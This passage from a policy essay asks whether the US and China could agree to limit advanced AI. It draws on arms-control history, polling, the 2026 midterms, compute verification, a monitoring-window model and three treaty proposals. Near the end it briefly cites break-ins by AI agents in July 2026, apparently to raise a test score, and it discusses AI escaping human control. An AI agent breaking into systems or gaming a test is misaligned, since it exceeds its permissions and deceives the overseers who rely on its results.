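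Soviet weakness does not fully explain the treaty either. Andropov faced many of the same economic problems and still walked out of the talks. The American side also had to accept the deal, which many conservatives hated. It helped that Reagan had already proposed the zero option and that most voters wanted an agreement. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. Public opinion probably played roughly the same role here as anger about fallout did in the test ban: it influenced what governments offered to give up and made it safer for them to agree, but it did not determine when the rival would agree.

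### What people want from AI

The closest thing to a freeze proposal for AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." More than 100,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon from the American right, and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations.

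The one-sentence statement leaves out who would enforce the ban and what would happen if a country ignored it. The freeze was explicitly mutual, but one person could sign this statement wanting a treaty with China while another wanted an American law and had not thought about China.

Around the same time, the institute polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who would always oppose it. The two groups would disagree if scientists ever announced that it was safe.

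A more recent poll has less ambitious questions and no connection to a campaign. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of these, 64 per cent thought AI development in the United States was too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The share who thought it was too fast was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

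AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many gave protecting workers that rating, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China.

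This poll may overstate public support for restraint. Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that AI should escape human control, and people could rate any number of goals as very important without having to choose between them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a treaty led by the United States and China, but they admit that it would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Some voters would feel those costs themselves, because Axios reports that about a third of American wealth is in shares that depend on AI. A poll that mentioned these costs might get quite different answers.

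People's concerns about AI are also often about problems that a government can deal with at home. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Congress could protect truck drivers without an agreement with China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 8 in 10 Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed AI development. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must therefore have wanted both, and a president could satisfy them by regulating AI at home while still racing to stay ahead of other countries.

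Attitudes to AI differ a good deal between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, and some people may have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes, but the 44-point gap is still too large to dismiss.

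### The 2026 midterms and the superintelligence bill

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that AI was a newly prominent issue and that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

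*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, is more cautious about the election. It says AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly while groups that favour safety rules did well, and in the article's view strong legislation has become much more likely.

An issue can be prominent in a campaign without changing many votes, so the two accounts mostly differ in emphasis. The campaign groups' record is harder to interpret, because when one party wins by so much, a group that happened to back more of its candidates will look influential whatever its advertisements were about. Politicians may still conclude that supporting AI rules is safe and opposing them is risky, and that belief could affect their votes even if it is wrong.

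Voters who wanted tougher rules had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI, but the Democrats had little advantage. On this issue, 23 per cent trusted them more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Because voters in both parties are concerned, a bipartisan law is easier to pass, but neither party has much reason to fear losing voters over AI.

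The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics think the definition of a precursor is far too broad. Reason magazine titled its November article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Newsweek (2026) reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban.

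The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Casar has named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban has a better chance, since it would affect fewer products and addresses a danger that AI companies themselves have described, but Trump could veto it too.

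Even if Congress passed a ban, it would not commit any other country to one. Congress can restrict American companies, hold hearings and make it embarrassing for a president to refuse talks, but it can't negotiate with China. A treaty needs a president who wants one and the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A domestic law might help by showing Beijing that the United States was serious about restraint. Opponents would answer that it gave away the main thing the United States had to offer before China had promised anything.

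### When fear of the rival wins

Americans in the 1980s feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and politicians could appeal to either fear. A poll in Time (1984) found that many people were anxious about war but not hostile to the Soviet people, and that they wanted Reagan to meet Andropov. As the two governments prepared for new talks, the Los Angeles Times (1985) found that Americans deeply doubted that Moscow would keep any arms agreement. Fear of war and distrust of Moscow explain why Americans could strongly support a mutual freeze while strongly opposing a unilateral one.

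Elections can also reward a politician for exaggerating a rival's lead. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap," accusing the government of letting the Soviet Union get ahead. The United States was well ahead, as satellite photographs soon confirmed, but Kennedy's administration still built many more missiles. Politicians could easily exaggerate a rival's lead in AI too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American companies.

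Most Americans don't seem to think this way about AI now, given how low competition with China ranked in the AP-NORC poll. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press she didn't see why Chinese development meant that Americans had to do the same. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think competition was important, and a dramatic Chinese breakthrough could change minds quickly. The advice in Hopkins's memo would still work. A politician can agree with frightened voters that AI is terrifying, then tell them that this is why America must build it first.

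### Public opinion in China

Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders, and the government censors what they read and write, but it still pays attention to what makes them angry. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against strict COVID-19 controls, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The protests may have hurried the decision, but the virus was spreading anyway and the controls were damaging the economy.

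China has had something like its own *The Day After*. In February 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution, and people watched it online more than 100 million times within days. The environment minister praised it, but about a week after its release the authorities had it removed from Chinese websites. The government was already trying to reduce pollution and was willing to let people worry about it, until it looked as if that worry could become a movement.

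Public concern about AI in China will probably have the most effect on how the government handles domestic problems such as lost jobs, scams and harm to children, because it can respond to these without conceding anything to the United States. A Chinese freeze movement is very unlikely, because organising one would be dangerous. The leadership can worry about superintelligence without public pressure, as a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal suggests, but it can also change its mind without explaining itself to voters.

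Nationalism may be a stronger constraint. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that Beijing sometimes allows anti-foreign protests and sometimes stops them, depending on whether it wants to look tough or keep room to compromise. It allowed demonstrations after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and prevented them after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. A Chinese leader who wanted an AI deal could probably keep critics quiet. But after the government has spent years telling people that America wants to hold China back, the leader would find it harder to present American inspectors in Chinese data centres as a victory.

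Chinese leaders can read American polls and watch American elections, but American leaders have no comparable way to find out what Chinese people want. If Chinese leaders already fear superintelligence, signs that American voters will punish politicians for racing to build it could reassure them that they can safely hold back. If they don't fear it, they would conclude from the same signs that the United States may slow down by itself and that they only have to wait.

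## Can better verification make an agreement possible?

A government that suspects its rival would use a slowdown to get ahead will want to see what the rival is doing. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on how to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Much of the remaining disagreement was over the number of inspections allowed on Soviet territory each year. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three, and Washington was asking for seven.

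### Three inspections or seven

Both sides could detect tests in the air or under the sea from a distance, but on a seismograph an underground test looked much like an earthquake. Scientists had only one accepted way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. Background noise often hid this first movement, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites where the readings were unclear.

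The number of visits they needed depended on the number of doubtful events. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how badly American experts overestimated that number. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By 1962 the American estimate for the Soviet Union alone was 10 to 15 doubtful events a year, though this estimate was for larger explosions.

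Suppose there were 12 suspicious seismic events, and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 58 per cent chance of visiting it with seven inspections and a 25 per cent chance with three. Seismology could not determine which chance was good enough. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach people who want limits on AI, Daley (2026) points out that each number of inspections was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept.

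The two sides also misunderstood each other. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets thought after two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean that he would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. Washington lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, but in July Khrushchev refused to allow any. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty.

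A discovery from the same year would have helped. Seismologists found that most earthquakes produce surface waves 5 to 10 times as strong as any they had recorded from comparable explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s the United States could monitor underground tests as well as it had wanted to in 1963. Almost none of Romney's hundreds of confusing earthquakes could still be mistaken for explosions, so three inspections a year would have been plenty.

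Better seismology had removed one objection to a complete ban, but opponents of a ban had others, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. President Jimmy Carter seemed close to a complete ban in the late 1970s but drew back, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009), after hearing that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones.

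### Instruments that did help

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, but in 1972 they agreed to fairly similar limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the difference to spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission. Satellites were probably not the only reason. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also built many more missiles, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority.

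Better measurement can also clear an innocent rival. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, partly because President Ronald Reagan doubted that it could monitor Soviet tests. Some of the difficulty came from the rock. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists later used to relate an explosion's magnitude, m, to its yield in kilotons, Y:

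- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula would put it at nearly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union was committing a large-scale violation. Statistical studies later found that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and new verification rules followed. *The politics of verification* credits these negotiations with changing attitudes to Soviet compliance, but adds that technical arguments had also helped people who simply wanted to keep testing.

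### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating cannot explain why arms control is so rare. A state that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement can allow inspections, which cost far less than an arms race. But inspectors checking a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, or how weak the country is.

Monitoring therefore has to be likely enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. The faster cheating would succeed and the more it would change the balance of power, the more likely detection must be. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no agreement is possible. Satellites help because they can make detection likely enough without inspectors entering a site.

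Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected him from assassination, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

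Britain faced a similar problem between the world wars, with less deadly consequences. It accepted limits on battleships, which spies could easily count, but resisted inspections of its land and air forces. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France might then stop believing British promises of protection.

Inspections can be designed to protect secrets. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side watched the gate of one of the other's factories. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*,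 by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states could reach an AGI agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. With perfect monitoring, the victim would detect cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that breakout would be too easy and too tempting would then be much weaker.

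Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve customers, spies and soldiers, and that inspecting it could show how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Using AI to carry out inspections makes this exposure worse, because a system that can spot a banned training run in a data centre's records may also be able to work out a laboratory's research schedule from them. Daley fears a loop in which a state afraid of spying hands over less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and the state becomes more afraid.

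### What could inspectors check?

No government inspects another's AI development under a treaty, but some of the necessary tools exist.

| What to check | What works today | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tracing many sales from a few manufacturers | A shared register and compulsory location checks |
| Large data centres | Finding them by satellite | Declaring them to a rival and admitting its inspectors |
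| Power use | Metering by utilities | Sharing the readings with a rival |
| Type of computation | Logs that operators keep for themselves | Tamper-evident logs that a rival would trust |
| People | Inspections in other industries, and occasional defectors | An AI inspectorate and treaty protection for whistleblowers |

Chips are a good place to start because few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and look for it later. A chip could also help prove its location by responding to a signal from a known place. If the response comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

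However, existing chip controls have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. It also cites a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Checking a chip's location would not reveal who was using it through the cloud. China also makes its own AI chips, which can't be counted using foreign manufacturers' records.

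Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. For example, roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold, in about three months. They would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A secret project with only 1,000 of these chips would draw little more than one megawatt but would need about eight years.

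Inspectors cannot tell from power readings whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so they would need some information about the computation. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat short sections of it to check that the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a laboratory had falsified the records of 5 per cent of its chips, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips.

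This only works for chips that inspectors know about, and the records could give away trade secrets. Cryptography might let a chip prove that it obeyed a limit without revealing anything else. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. It is still a matter of conjecture whether a whole inspection system could withstand a government determined to cheat or spy.

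Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a new international inspectorate for AI. It would continuously watch data on power, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Hiring these inspectors would be difficult because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

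Insiders may notice violations that monitoring instruments miss. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that the United States learned much of what Iraq was hiding after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. These revelations mattered a great deal, but negotiators can't design a treaty around such chance events. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years without a senior defector.

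### How long would a government have to respond?

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to act. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time governments would have during an AI pause. In the main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly kept improving its AI from the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because about four-fifths of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there is less to pick up as it gets closer.

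Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it to use. A follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries would stay the same throughout.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1. Let m be the average rate at which monitoring would expose a cheat, in findings per month, and w the number of months in which the other country could still respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does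 not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. It costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. That would expose a cheat after 18 months on average. A voluntary agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. With m at its maximum, w has to be at least

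0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on at least one country would do better to refuse the deal.

Cheaper monitoring could therefore itself prompt an agreement. In the example, halving its cost keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, close to the end of the three-year pause, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If both countries promise to do the same safety research and inspectors check that they do, the limit rises to month 25.5 because cooperation becomes safer and more valuable.

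Close rivals have less time. If a follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. No agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost.

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating in this model has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, so a country reckless enough to try anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of discovery to 95 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from cooperating. A government that thought one successful breakout would ruin it might consider the minimum too risky but be unwilling to bear the cost of better monitoring.

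The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the scenario that supplies many of Gan's numbers, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so the threat would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work. At the original cost, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

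The dates are much less reliable than the logic, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model also assumes that being overtaken for a while is a serious loss, although under its own figures for technical progress, a leader overtaken by a follower that cheated from the first day would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule. The monitoring cost covers money and staff but leaves out the exposure of military secrets, which worries Coe and Vaynman. Including it could make the deadline much earlier. Limiting new chips during the pause should make the deadline later, since there is a deadline only because computing power keeps growing.

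### The record of verified agreements

Governments have mostly stopped making agreements with serious inspections. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in an Alva Myrdal Centre database. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

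One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing mainly Western support for Ukraine. Satellites could still count missiles as well as before, but Russia no longer wanted American inspectors on its bases.

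Wan and colleagues call this the "Great Expiry" and conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The decline is real, but their count exaggerates it because it covers new agreements and leaves out the continuing work of older ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The 1990s were also unusual, because the Cold War had just ended and Russia badly wanted good relations with the West.

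Sensors, satellites and computers improved enormously after 2000, yet governments reached almost no new verified arms control agreements, which suggests that better technology is not enough by itself. It probably matters most when governments already want a deal and monitoring is the obstacle. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

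### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an AI agreement so that it can gain an advantage by breaking it. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind, so a rule that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They also see nothing for inspectors to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

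Their own proposal undermines that last argument. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools, and to enforce this strictly. Strict enforcement would require American officials to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what treaty inspectors would need to know. Export controls can still slow a rival if some chips get through, but a similar gap in a treaty might allow the breakout it was meant to prevent.

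Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need about 1,300 in three years and draw less than two megawatts. Inspectors could lower the legal limit each year, but they would have to watch more and more ordinary businesses. Models can also gain new abilities by spending longer on each answer, with no new training run to detect.

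Pausing research as well as training would slow this progress, but a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large training runs. An agreement based on computing power would therefore probably work for a few years at most. That could be enough time for governments to develop better methods, but it could be dangerous if they kept relying on the limit after it stopped being effective.

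Sceptics can also make cheating sound easier than it is. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. The idea was sound, and it alarmed supporters of a test ban. But by 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on plans for a cavity to test just 100 tons, and had not started building it. A secret AI project would have practical difficulties too, such as buying thousands of chips and recruiting people who could keep quiet. Daley recommends that experts from both sides test such schemes together before negotiating positions harden, so that officials argue about measured risks.

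The hardest objection is that governments may not act when inspectors catch a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Some past cases support this. The Allies knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 missile treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. In Gan's main example, a government that waited five years to leave an agreement would lose the race in a fraction of that time.

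Agreeing on penalties in advance might help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments often hesitate to accuse a country with powerful allies. A president would still have to decide whether to restart a dangerous race based on evidence that might be wrong.

Daley suggests a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would declare any very large training run beforehand but be free to carry it out. Each would have less reason to fear a surprise, and a missed violation would do less damage than under a pause. But the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival if it expected its lead to be permanent.

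## Can a treaty create the trust it seems to need?

Governments normally sign a treaty because they already want the same thing, but signing one might also bring rivals closer together, or at least lead them to trust each other a little more.

A treaty gives rivals a common text, so they can argue about whether someone has broken a particular article rather than about each other's intentions. The same officials meet year after year. Governments pass laws and hire staff to carry out the treaty, and the staff then have a stake in keeping it going. In time, a once ordinary practice can become embarrassing even for countries outside the treaty. France and China never signed the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the open air, but both had stopped such tests by the end of 1980. Effects like these are hard to prove, because governments prefer to sign treaties they would have obeyed anyway.

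### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and opened it for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

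Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Nearly all the countries that joined without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them. The five original nuclear powers have a worse record on their promise to pursue disarmament. Four of them have far fewer warheads than they did during the Cold War, but China has been building more, and none of the five is close to giving up its weapons.

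It is unclear how much of this is due to the treaty. Kennedy was warning about what could happen, and many countries that could have built a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan dropped secret programmes in the 1970s under American pressure. Countries that did not want a bomb were also the most likely to sign. A 2016 study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for how likely each country was to join and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This suggests that the treaty did more than attract countries that weren't interested in a bomb, though no statistical adjustment can fully account for what governments privately want.

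The United States and the Soviet Union already shared the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because both were uneasy about a West German bomb. They kept working together on it even when relations between them were very bad. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. American and Soviet officials were still meeting regularly about proliferation in the early 1980s, when their governments agreed on little else. They trusted each other on proliferation even while they were building thousands more warheads for use against each other.

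Argentina and Brazil built trust before they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both had refused to join for decades because they considered it unfair. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency.

Members can also abandon a standard of conduct when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. They had complied with it for years and were among the countries one would expect to take it most seriously.

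The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model for AI because it demanded the most from countries that were behind, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries that are ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, offers one reason those countries might accept limits. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owners and are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator at home. He thinks superintelligence poses both dangers. If the leading countries' governments came to agree with him, they would have a reason to limit themselves that the nuclear powers of 1968 did not have.

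### Three proposals for AI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose president is Nate Soares, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* came out on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is a year-by-year story about what its authors think governments should do. Another nonprofit, the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in Time in late 2024.

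| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits begin | When the agreement takes effect | In 2029, in the story | When AI comes too close to escaping control |
| Parties | The US and China first, then every country if possible | The US and China first, then others with major AI programmes or a role in making chips | At least the US and China |
| Limits | A cap on training and a ban on some research | No runaway self-improvement, and open research | A halt to potentially unsafe training |
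| Enforcement | Sanctions and export controls, then disruption of forbidden projects | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres | Members check one another, with no stated penalties |
| End | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades | Superintelligence in 2040, or later if it is still unsafe | No date |

The MIRI draft has the strictest limits. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for stricter rules. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would therefore also cover many university laboratories and small companies.

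The draft also restricts research, though it acknowledges that this is normally a bad idea. Without that restriction, better methods would soon let companies train more powerful models while staying under the cap.

In Plan A, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. They stop development for about six months while they set up monitoring. AI then improves gradually until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts, and governments pause again. Huge numbers of these AIs spend the following years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

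Plan A handles research almost the opposite way from the MIRI draft. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though not the models themselves. Kokotajlo thinks this would let outside scientists spot dangerous methods and let other companies and countries catch up, so nobody would have a commanding lead. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research could lead someone to a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, since each could then use it in secret.

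The two plans rest on different assumptions about what drives AI progress. If progress depends mainly on enormous data centres, openness is fairly safe and builds a good deal of trust. If one clever idea could replace most of the chips, publishing it would be disastrous, and sharing it secretly between two governments might not be much better.

### An agreement that waits for danger

The conditional treaty is for governments that disagree about how close the danger is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had already recommended "if-then commitments", which take effect only if AI shows certain dangerous abilities. Under the proposed treaty, countries would make such a commitment to each other. Development would continue as normal until a model came too close to escaping human control. Members would then halt potentially unsafe training within their borders.

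Some invented numbers show why this form might attract sceptics. Suppose a halt would cost a country 10 and losing control of AI would cost it H. One leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will reach the danger line, and another puts it at 5 per cent. An immediate halt makes sense to the first leader if H is above 20, but to the second only if H is above 200. Under the conditional treaty, the country pays for a halt only if AI does reach the line. If p is the chance of that, signing makes sense when

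pH > 10p.

The p cancels out, so both leaders should sign if H is above 10. They don't have to agree on how likely the danger is, only that a halt would do more good than harm if the danger came.

But this assumes that whoever watches the line never makes a mistake. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm when AI has not reached it. Signing then makes sense when

pH > 10(p + 0.2(1 − p)),

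which requires H to be above 12 for the worried leader and above 48 for the sceptical one. The disagreement that the treaty was meant to avoid has partly come back, because someone who doubts the danger expects most alarms to be false.

The proposers want the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere to decide when the line has been crossed. The institutes have experience testing models and are independent of the companies, but not of their governments. If any one institute could make the decision, a country that was behind could use its own institute to stop the leader. If the American and Chinese institutes both had to agree, the leader could block a halt indefinitely. A tie-breaking rule would help only if both governments trusted whoever broke the tie.

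Two competent institutes could have disagreed about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. One could have called them a loss of control, and the other could have answered that the agents were only trying to raise a test score.

Once the line had been crossed, a company could continue only if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, or once in 50,000 years. This figure comes from nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data for AI. Few companies could meet such a standard honestly, so the first declaration would probably amount to a ban on more powerful general-purpose models.

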